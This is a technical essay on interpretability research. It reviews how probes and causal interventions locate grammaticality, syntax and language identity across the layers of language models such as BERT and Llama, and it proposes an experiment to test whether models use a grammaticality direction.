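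Conditioning changed the results for parts of speech. In RoBERTa, the conditional profile shows that only the part-of-speech information already available from the word itself fades in the later layers, while the information that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. An ordinary profile suggests that part-of-speech information fades in general. In ELMo, the first layer's lead over the second on parts of speech shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

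Applying this to grammaticality would require a different baseline, because the full stop's layer 0 vector is the same in every sentence. The average of all the word vectors in the sentence would be better, since He and colleagues found that such averages alone are nearly enough to solve 26 of the BLiMP datasets.

Kunz and Kuhlmann made the comparison local. Their baseline for each layer is the layer just before it:

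gain at layer *i* = accuracy on [*h*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i−1</sub>] − accuracy on *h*<sub>i−1</sub> alone

This has a simple meaning for a linear probe. If *o*<sub>i</sub> is the output that layer *i* adds to the residual stream, then *h*<sub>i</sub> = *h*<sub>i−1</sub> + *o*<sub>i</sub>, and for any weights *w* and *v*

*w* · *h*<sub>i</sub> + *v* · *h*<sub>i−1</sub> = *w* · *o*<sub>i</sub> + (*w* + *v*) · *h*<sub>i−1</sub>

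A probe that sees both hidden states can therefore do exactly what a probe could do with the old stream and the layer's own output. The gain measures how much that output helps. (Kunz and Kuhlmann used a small neural network as their probe, and BERT rescales its vectors after each addition, so the equation does not strictly apply to their results.)

The table gives averages over their seven BERT models, with the range in brackets.

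| What the probe predicts | Layer with the best accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of all gains in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the word's head | 6.1 (5–9) | 2.1 (1–4) | 67% |
| Position of the head's head | 6.7 (5–9) | 2.0 (1–3) | 61% |
| Part of speech, where it is the word's usual one | 3.6 (2–6) | 2.1 (1–4) | 76% |
| Part of speech, where it is not | 6.1 (4–11) | 1.3 (1–2) | 77% |

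Accuracy on both head-finding tasks peaks around the middle of the network, but most of the improvement comes in the first three layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the most helpful features are in shallower layers than the peaks imply. They also warn that the results vary a good deal between models, and that information can skip layers through the residual stream. If the amount of readable information rose and fell repeatedly across layers, the gain at any one layer would mean little.

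Local gains have another weakness, which matters more for grammaticality. AUC cannot exceed 1, so equal contributions produce smaller gains as the score rises. In this invented example, each of six layers moves the class means another half standard deviation apart.

| Layer | Separation *d* | AUC | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.760 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.095 |
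| 4 | 2.0 | 0.921 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.961 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.983 | 0.022 |

The first three layers account for half of the gain in *d* but 74% of the gain in AUC. This distortion should be small in Kunz and Kuhlmann's head-finding tasks, where accuracy stayed far below 100%, but it could be large for a probe on scrambled sentences, where AUC comes close to 1. Converting each AUC back into *d* before taking differences would remove most of the distortion.

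*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* considers only layers whose accuracy is close to the peak, and picks the one where the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply. This rules out the earliest layers, where Kunz and Kuhlmann found most of the gain. The paper argues that the model is building the concept at the chosen layer. That is a reasonable guess, but a steep rise in a probe's score is only correlational evidence, and the scores of separately trained probes may not be on the same scale.

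### The sparse probes as a test case

In Wang and colleagues' results, where syntax appears to be encoded depends heavily on the method. Ordinary probes did best in the middle layers, while the sparse probes drew most on the last layer.

Wang and colleagues report that even the smallest sparse probes, which use roughly 4 to 16 coordinates depending on the model, work well on BLiMP. They suggest that grammaticality can potentially be localised to a handful of coordinates, which they call neurons.

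Probes on randomly chosen coordinates also succeed, which is evidence against the signal being confined to a handful of coordinates. If it were, a random choice of equally many would nearly always miss them, and the probe would perform at chance. It seems more likely that many coordinates each carry a little of the signal and that the sparse probe selects some of the most informative ones.

Wang and colleagues set the number of coordinates in advance, so it isn't a finding about the model either. Their result shows that about ten coordinates can be enough for a useful probe, but not that the model itself represents grammaticality with ten.

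The concentration in the last layer is also hard to interpret, because the residual stream produces near-copies of the same coordinate. Suppose layer 11 of a 32-layer model writes a useful signal into coordinate 700 and later layers barely change it. The probe's input then contains 22 near-copies of that signal, one from each of layers 11 to 32. The sparse probe's penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, so a weight of 1 on one copy has the same penalty as weights of 0.5 on two. The penalty is also the same whether the weight is on layer 11 or layer 32, so tiny differences between the copies determine which one gets it. An ordinary probe's penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so the same split would halve the penalty, and the weight would tend to spread over all the copies.

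Differences in scale could systematically favour the last layer, because hidden states often grow with depth as each layer adds to them. If a coordinate varies twice as much at layer 32 as at layer 11, half the weight is enough for the same effect there, so the penalty is halved. Standardising every coordinate would remove this advantage. Wang and colleagues describe standardising the inputs of their ordinary probes but don't mention it for the sparse ones. If they left it out, which their public code should show, scale alone might explain much of the concentration in the last layer.

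A better test would fit a separate sparse probe at each layer, using the same number of standardised coordinates, and compare the scores. Repeating the fit on resampled sentences would also show whether the probe consistently selects the same coordinates or switches between ones that are near-copies of each other.

A good score is also weak evidence of how much of the hidden state concerns grammar. For example, in *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a speech model that identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, using the best layer for each. This does not mean that the speaker's identity shapes the model's vectors more than the speech sound does.

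Their alternative is to predict the hidden state from a set of known features, rather than the features from the hidden state. They then remove one feature and measure how much the unexplained variance increases. In their experiments, syntactic features explained some variance that word meanings and forms did not.

Grammaticality could account for a tiny share of the variance in a hidden state even when a probe predicts it almost perfectly. For example, if a hidden state has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within each class, and the class means are 3 standard deviations apart along one direction, the AUC is 0.98, but grammaticality accounts for only about 0.05% of the total variance. Shen and colleagues' method could measure this share at each layer, and the layer with the largest share may not have the highest AUC.

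### When a falling score means a new format

In many models, grammaticality probes score slightly lower in the late layers. This could mean that the model has discarded some of the information, or only that it now stores it in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read. *Understanding Large Language Models* mentions the same two possibilities for information about truth. At least some of the grammaticality signal survives in linear form, because Li and Kim found it in the last layer of all 25 of their models.

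Models do seem to encode some other properties differently at different depths. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) reports that the encoding of word identity becomes increasingly non-linear in deeper layers, while inflection, such as singular or plural, stays linearly readable at every depth. A linear probe for word identity would therefore become less accurate in deeper layers, even where a more flexible probe could still recover the word.

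A format can also change between layers while a linear probe can still separate the two classes, if the direction that separates them turns or reverses. Training a new probe at every layer hides this change because each probe learns the new direction. Researchers can detect it by training a probe at one layer and testing it at another.

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, did this for word order in Modern Greek. Greek case endings show who did what, so "Anna saw the dog" can begin with either the subject or the verb. They built 128 sentences containing a relative clause in one of these two orders, with the same words in both versions. Both orders are grammatical, so the study is about word order, not grammaticality. The main model was a Greek version of Llama-3.1-8B.

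Probes distinguished verb-first from standard word order best in the middle layers, and their performance declined towards chance in the final layers. Within roughly layers 5 to 19, a probe trained at one layer usually worked at the others too, which suggests a shared format. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on early layers. The probe's coefficients reversed sign around layer 22, so features that had indicated the verb-first order now indicated the standard one. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the standard form rather than only losing information about it.

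In the early layers, their late-layer probe classified nearly every sentence as standard, including 99.3% of the verb-first sentences and 98.0% of the standard ones. They take the 99.3%, their most striking figure, as a sign of recoding in a particular direction. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that had reversed would get both kinds of sentence wrong. The result could easily happen if the features have different typical values in early and late layers, which would put almost all the sentences on one side of the cut-off.

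The below-chance AUC is better evidence of a reversal because it does not depend on a cut-off. The same broad pattern appeared with 1,024 sentences and in two closely related models. However, Zacharopoulos and colleagues reduced each layer's hidden states to four summary statistics (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) before fitting the probes, so the reversal concerns the signs of only four coefficients. Those signs are poorly determined in the last few layers, where the probes perform barely above chance.

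A reversal in the full hidden states would be more informative. If *w* is a probe trained at layer *i*, its weighted sum at a later layer *j* is

*w* · *h*<sub>j</sub> = *w* · *h*<sub>i</sub> + *w* · (*o*<sub>i+1</sub> + … + *o*<sub>j</sub>)

The original signal is still in the sum, so the probe can rank sentences backwards at layer *j* only if the layers in between add enough in the opposite direction to outweigh it. The same conclusion does not follow from summary statistics, because they are not simple sums of what the layers add.

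*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer reversal on a different task, distinguishing a model's successful predictions from its failed ones. In two models, probes trained on early layers were wrong about 86% of the time when tested on late layers. With balanced classes, a misplaced cut-off would produce only about 50% errors, so the probes must have ranked many cases the wrong way round. According to the paper, a shift in the distribution of the hidden states could also contribute.

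The same test would be easy to run on grammaticality, since Wang and colleagues already have a probe for every layer. They could apply the layer 11 probe of Llama-3.1-8B to the hidden states at layer 25. If it still worked well, the signal would have persisted in much the same direction. If it failed but the probe trained at layer 25 succeeded, the information would still be there but encoded differently. There would be reason to suspect that the information was gone only if both probes did badly, and even then a non-linear probe might find it.

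### A verdict is not a parse

Even if layer 11 were where the model encodes grammaticality, it would not follow that the model encodes syntax there. A grammaticality probe gives each sentence a single score, while syntax includes the whole pattern of relations among the words.

Linguists often represent this pattern as a dependency tree, in which every word except one links to its head. The nine words of "The key to the cabinets is on the table" can form about 4.8 million different trees, ignoring the direction of the links. Changing "is" to "are" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the intended tree the same, and thousands of grammatical sentences with different trees all get the same verdict, "grammatical".

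A different kind of probe looks for the tree itself. The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix B such that, for any two words *i* and *j* in a sentence,

‖B(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>)‖² ≈ number of links between words *i* and *j* in the tree

The predicted tree is then the one that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "cat" is next to "moves" but two links away from it in the syntax tree, through "mouse". A successful probe must place "moves" closer to "mouse" than to "cat".

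Even this probe recovers syntax imperfectly. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that structural probes tend to link words because they are near each other. A distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the most deeply embedded words, the trained probe did no better than distances between the raw hidden states. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes measure something other than likelihood.

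Ungrammatical verb forms also disturbed the predicted links, so acceptability and syntactic structure are not completely separate in the model. A model that detects the error in "The key to the cabinets are" has presumably identified "key" as the subject at some point. But the hidden state at the full stop might contain only the result of comparing the subject with the verb, with the structure represented at other words or in earlier layers.

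Different parts of the tree also become readable at different depths. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained structural probes on BERT using weighted averages of all layers up to a given layer ℓ. If S(ℓ) is the share of links that the probe gets right, the method summarises the rise as an expected layer:

E = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / Σ [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)]

The expected layer is an average that weights each layer by how much it improves the score. Links within short phrases, such as the subject or the object, had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. BERT therefore seems to build small phrases first and then join them into a clause. The usual decline in the later layers did not appear, because the weighted average still includes the earlier layers.

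The expected layer has the same problem when scores approach a ceiling. In the example with six equal contributions, it is 2.6, although the contributions are centred on 3.5. Comparisons between structures with different final scores need the same caution.

*Derivational Probing* also found that the layers at which the main clause structure emerged differed between sentences whose subject-verb agreement BERT judged correctly and those it got wrong. However, BERT-base got only 16 of the 1,000 sentence pairs wrong, and the error bars show variation across random seeds for the probe, not the uncertainty from having so few failures.

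If phrases and clauses emerge at different depths, the model does not encode syntax in any single layer. Studies may disagree about the location because they measure different parts of syntax. *Echoes of BERT* places syntax in the early layers, while most of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed found it most readable in the middle layers.

### What middle-layer peaks do support

The peaks are still meaningful because they recur across models, methods and research teams, which noise alone would not produce. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that structural probes do best in the first half of the network in most of the models it examined. Five of the six peaks Wang and colleagues found are also in the first half, although their probes predicted acceptability rather than syntax trees. Graichen and colleagues report that 85% of 147 probing studies recovered syntactic information,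 and they consider this substantial evidence even if some failures went unpublished.

But the agreement on middle layers extends beyond syntax. Probes detect truth best at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and grammaticality best at layer 11 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Almost any property that depends on context and matters little for predicting the next word could produce a peak in probe performance between the first and last layers.

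The peak gives only an upper limit on how many layers the model needs to make grammaticality linearly readable. If a probe predicts grammaticality well from the hidden state at layer 11, the first 11 layers are enough, because that state does not depend on later layers. The conclusion about truth in *Understanding Large Language Models* is sound in this limited sense. The first layer that scores close to the maximum gives a tighter limit than the peak.

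Comparing layers is also legitimate when the kind of probe stays fixed. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends using probes for "representational localization rather than causal responsibility". Localisation here means finding where a given kind of probe can read a property. For Llama-3.1-8B, the justified claim is that a logistic probe trained on ordinary and scrambled English sentences reads grammaticality from the last token about as well at layer 11 as at any other layer.

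## Does the model use the information the probe reads?

A probe's score depends only on the hidden states and their labels, not on how the rest of the network turns those states into predictions. A probe can therefore succeed on information that the model never uses.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The model writes +1 into both for a grammatical sentence and −1 into both for an ungrammatical one, but later layers read only the second. A probe on the first coordinate classifies every sentence correctly, yet changing that coordinate would not alter a single prediction. More generally, let *m*(*h*) be some output of the model, such as the log probability of a word. A small shift of size α along a direction *d* changes this output by about

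α · (∇*m*(*h*) · *d*)

where the gradient ∇*m*(*h*) lists how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. Fitting a probe never involves this gradient, so the output may hardly respond to the probe's direction.

A probe on the last token reads a hidden state that cannot have influenced the sentence's string probability. The model predicts each token from the hidden states before it, so it has already given every token in the sentence a probability before it processes the last one. It could use that hidden state only to predict the text that follows.

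A model can write grammatically without classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. To give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinets", it needs to encode that the subject is singular, and there is no error yet to detect. A signal that the sentence contains an error can arise only after the error appears. It could still help the model predict later text if errors tend to occur together.

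Studies of other properties have found information that models encode but don't use in the expected way. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied vectors that carry information from a model's context. Editing what these vectors encoded about a verb's preferred sentence structure changed which structures the model favoured. The vectors also encoded error signals that could have driven learning from the context, but the model did not use these signals in language production. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a direction that separated repeated from non-repeated cases at a stage of training when a model scored below chance. Removing this direction made the model's predictions worse, though it should have improved them if the direction had caused the errors.

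### Do models with better syntax probes have better grammar?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Ananth Agarwal and co-workers tested whether probe scores predict how well a model handles grammar. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, all of which recover a sentence's dependency tree:

- The structural probe predicts the distance between each pair of words in the tree.
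- The orthogonal structural probe does the same, but can only rotate the hidden states and rescale their coordinates.
- The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on.

For each model, they applied the probes from the best-parsing layer to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They then fitted a straight line across the models,

BLiMP pair accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (share of tree links the probe gets right)

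where pair accuracy comes from string probability, or a close substitute for models that don't predict text from left to right.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | *p*-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the regression line explains, corrected for the number of predictors. For the structural probe, it is about 5%, and the line's slope is not statistically significant.

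Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, which ignores context. They used it to check whether higher-quality hidden states improve every kind of probe. Adding the control to the regression lowered the structural probe's slope to 0.109. For the head-word probe, adding the control improved the fit significantly, but the two probes together explained only 9% of the variation.

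Anaphor agreement was the only BLiMP phenomenon that had a significant relationship with a tree probe. But the control also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms, so one significant result among so many tests is weak evidence.

They also checked whether the structural probe found the one link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb, in single sentences from four difficult sets of pairs. In three of the four sets, finding this link agreed with choosing the right sentence 40% to 60% of the time in most models, about as often as two unrelated tests would agree if each succeeded half the time.

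These results show that how well a probe recovers a parse is a poor guide to the model's grammatical accuracy, but they don't establish that the two are unrelated. The *p*-value of 0.117 implies a standard error of about 0.08, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope. The upper end would be a modest relationship, in which models whose probes recover 10 percentage points more of the links average 3 points higher in BLiMP accuracy.

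A weak correlation across models also does not show that any one model does not use its syntactic information. Every model might use the information the probe reads, and their BLiMP scores might differ for other reasons, such as how well they handle rare words. Agarwal and colleagues did not change any hidden states, so their study cannot directly test whether the models use this information.

The study also did not test grammaticality probes, which predict whether a sentence is grammatical instead of predicting its syntax tree. Running the same regression on Li and Kim's 25 models would probably show a correlation, because probe scores and BLiMP accuracy both tend to improve with model size. But that correlation would be little evidence about whether the models use the information the probe reads.

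### Three ways to change a hidden state

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden state along it and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Graichen and colleagues report that only 19% of the studies in their review intervene this way. The three interventions below all use a direction *d* of length 1.

**Adding a direction.** Researchers push the hidden state along *d* while the model is running:

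*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

If the output changes as expected, the direction is enough to produce the effect. But a large α can push *h* far outside its normal range, so the result may be weak evidence of what the model does with ordinary text.

**Projecting a direction out.** They set the coordinate along *d* to its average value and leave everything at right angles to *d* unchanged:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − μ) · *d*) *d*

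Here μ is the mean hidden state. If a behaviour disappears, the model needed this direction for it. If the behaviour remains, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

**Swapping a subspace.** They run the model on two inputs and replace part of one hidden state, *b*, with the corresponding part of the other, *s*:

*b*′ = *b* + ((*s* − *b*) · *d*) *d*

For example, if *b* = (3, 1), *s* = (−1, 4) and *d* = (1, 0), the result is (−1, 1). The model produced the new first coordinate for another sentence, so it is at least realistic. To swap several directions at once, one adds the corresponding terms for directions at right angles to each other.

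All three need a comparison with random changes, since almost any large change to a hidden state does some damage. For example, in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), disabling hidden states chosen for their role in syntax lowered BLiMP accuracy, but disabling random ones lowered it by almost the same amount. The gap was larger only when the researchers primed the model first.

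### Swapping a direction in syntactic islands

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) used swaps to study a case where a sentence's acceptability depends on its verbs. In "I know what she smiled at", "what" is the object of "smiled at", leaving a gap where the object would normally be. Such a gap usually sounds wrong after the second of two verbs joined by "and", as in "I know what she hates art and loves". Linguists call phrases that block a gap islands. But the effect varies, and people readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw".

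They first learned directions from simple pairs of sentences. A full stop can follow "I saw what she got", but "I saw that she got" needs an object, perhaps beginning with "the". At each layer and word position, they searched for the direction *d* along which swapping values between the two sentences did most to make the model predict the other sentence's continuation. They then applied these directions, without further training, to 33 templates with two joined verbs.

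The swaps worked best on the verb combinations where the model's predictions most clearly favored a gap. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models process these sentences with their ordinary mechanism for gaps, and that islands block that mechanism to varying degrees.

The swaps are better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because they changed the models' predictions. Success on the simple pairs alone would be weak evidence, since the search selects whatever direction changes the prediction. Boguraev and Mahowald therefore subtracted the effect of control directions learned from the same pairs with the labels flipped. The transfer to new constructions also supports the finding.

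In a further experiment, they learned directions that made the model treat unacceptable combinations as acceptable. These directions may reflect the kind of verb rather than a rule about islands, because the average word vector of the first verb and its complements was enough to separate all 16 combinations in this experiment.

Both experiments used three small models, with at most about 500 million parameters, and tested only one construction. The models' judgments of it seem to depend on how strongly they predict a gap, which doesn't require a general signal that a sentence is ungrammatical.

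### A causal profile for language identity

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, measured how the effect of intervening on a model's representation of a text's language varies with depth. Earlier studies had shown that a text's language is linearly decodable. At each layer, Srivastav found a direction that separated English from Chinese sentences, then added it or projected it out while the model generated text.

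In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, adding the direction at layer 18 to the hidden states for English prompts made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. The added vector was five times as long as the average distance between the two languages, but shorter vectors also worked at nearby layers.

Random directions are a fairly weak control. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.02, so a random push barely moves the language coordinate. The control does show that the size of the push alone doesn't switch the language. A direction that separates sentences by some other property, such as topic, would be a harder test.

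The effect varied greatly by layer. Switching from English to Chinese worked poorly at the early layers and at layer 12. Layers 17 to 23 gave fluent Chinese, and layer 24 gave Chinese that was often repetitive. Switching from Chinese to English worked smoothly through the middle layers. Switching from English to Spanish worked best at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21.

Projecting the direction out gave another pattern across layers. For Chinese prompts, doing this in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at its usual 89%, but doing it at layer 24 cut the share to 17.6%. Later layers can presumably restore information removed from an earlier one, but layer 24 is the last layer.

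Srivastav did not plot probe accuracy by layer, but no single accuracy curve could match all these profiles. For example, a probe that separates English from Chinese has one AUC at layer 12, but pushing the hidden state there works in one direction and fails in the other. So even if grammaticality probes do best at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model may respond most to changes at other layers.

### The closest test for grammaticality

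No published study seems to have intervened on the direction of a general grammaticality probe. Wang and colleagues report no interventions, and Li and Kim removed directions from their probe, not from the hidden states of a running model. They leave the causal questions to future work and note that grammatical information in the hidden states does not necessarily affect the output probabilities.

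Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, came closest to testing whether the model uses this information. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. They computed how much more active each feature was, on average, in BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than in its grammatical ones. They then set the features with the largest differences to zero and measured the change in each sentence's log probability, with an equal number of random features as a control.

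If these features detect errors and the model uses them to lower a sentence's probability, removing them should have three effects:

1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable.
2. Grammatical sentences stay about the same.
3. Ungrammatical sentences gain more than grammatical ones.

The first effect was significant in at least one layer for 59 of the 78 combinations of six models and 13 phenomena. But only one combination met all three conditions with statistical significance. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Hardy and Padó conclude that there is little support for a unified set of error detectors.

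The third condition was stricter than this description suggests. Its formula required the ungrammatical sentence to be more probable than the grammatical one after the features were removed, not just to gain more from their removal. A feature could therefore strengthen the model's preference for grammatical sentences and still fail this condition.

In their published GPT-2 results, ungrammatical sentences gained more than grammatical ones in 12 of the 13 phenomena after the random control is subtracted. The average difference was about 0.11, which makes the ungrammatical sentence roughly 11% more probable relative to its partner. This effect is small, and choosing the most favourable layer for each phenomenon may have inflated it, but it still suggests that the features have a slight influence specific to errors.

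For eight of the 13 phenomena, the best layer in GPT-2 was layer 10 of 12, the deepest that Hardy and Padó tested, although they describe the best layers as concentrated in the middle of the network. Individual features may also miss a signal that a probe can detect by combining many coordinates, so the study doesn't settle whether models use the probe's direction.

### An experiment that would test it

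The tools for a direct test already exist. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed the tense and aspect of generated text by adding directions found with probes. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) made a model's text more improbable, impossible or inconceivable by adding differences between class means, the same kind of vector as Li and Kim's θ. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed models' acceptability ratings of statements such as "Lions have manes" by shifting hidden states along directions for properties such as factual truth.

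For grammaticality, the main difficulty is that a shift at the full stop cannot change the probability of the sentence before it. One solution is to shift the full stop of one sentence and measure the effect on a minimal pair that comes next:

1. At each layer ℓ, compute the mass-mean direction θ<sub>ℓ</sub> from the full stops of ordinary and scrambled training sentences.
2. Choose an unrelated ordinary sentence *c* and a scrambled copy *c*′ that also ends in a full stop. Place each of them before a held-out BLiMP pair (*s*, *s*′), and compute the margin *M*(*c*) = log P(*s* | *c*) − log P(*s*′ | *c*), and likewise *M*(*c*′).
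3. Add θ<sub>ℓ</sub> to the hidden state at the full stop of *c*′, and subtract it at the full stop of *c*. Recompute both margins.
4. Repeat step 3 with many random directions of the same length as θ<sub>ℓ</sub>.

Averaged over pairs, the causal effect at layer ℓ is

*C*(ℓ) = ½ [ *M*(*c*′, +θ<sub>ℓ</sub>) − *M*(*c*′) + *M*(*c*) − *M*(*c*, −θ<sub>ℓ</sub>) ]

If the model uses the direction to predict whether the next sentence will contain errors, *C*(ℓ) should be positive and larger than nearly all the values for random directions. Combining the two shifts helps to separate this effect from general damage, which cancels if any shift of this size shrinks the margin by the same amount. Shifting by the full length of θ<sub>ℓ</sub> moves the average scrambled sentence exactly to the average ordinary one, so shift sizes are comparable across layers.

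Before shifting anything, researchers should check that the average of *M*(*c*) − *M*(*c*′) is clearly above zero. If a scrambled sentence doesn't weaken the model's preference for grammar in the next sentence, there is no effect to explain. There is some reason to expect an effect, because Ide and colleagues improved pair accuracy with an opening line that announces a grammatical sentence. Dividing *C*(ℓ) by the average difference would give the share of the effect that the direction accounts for. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses a similar share to measure, at 13 layers, how a model's earlier answer influences its next one.

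One could then plot *C*(ℓ) next to the probe's AUC at each layer, though the two curves probably would not peak at the same layer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, the share was 1 at the start of the network and fell as the information was copied to later tokens, and the same should happen here. After the last layer, the full stop's hidden state cannot affect any other position, so a shift there changes only the prediction of the next sentence's first token. The layers where *C*(ℓ) drops would show where the model reads the signal. If AUC stayed high beyond them, the probe would be detecting information that the model had finished using at that position.

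If *C*(ℓ) were no larger for this direction than for random ones at any layer, the model would probably not be using the direction at the full stop. It could still get the same information from the scrambled words, because tokens in the next sentence can attend to them directly. Researchers could test this by shifting every token of the first sentence, using directions fitted at those positions. They should also repeat the experiment by projecting the direction out instead of shifting along it, since the two interventions gave very different profiles for language identity.
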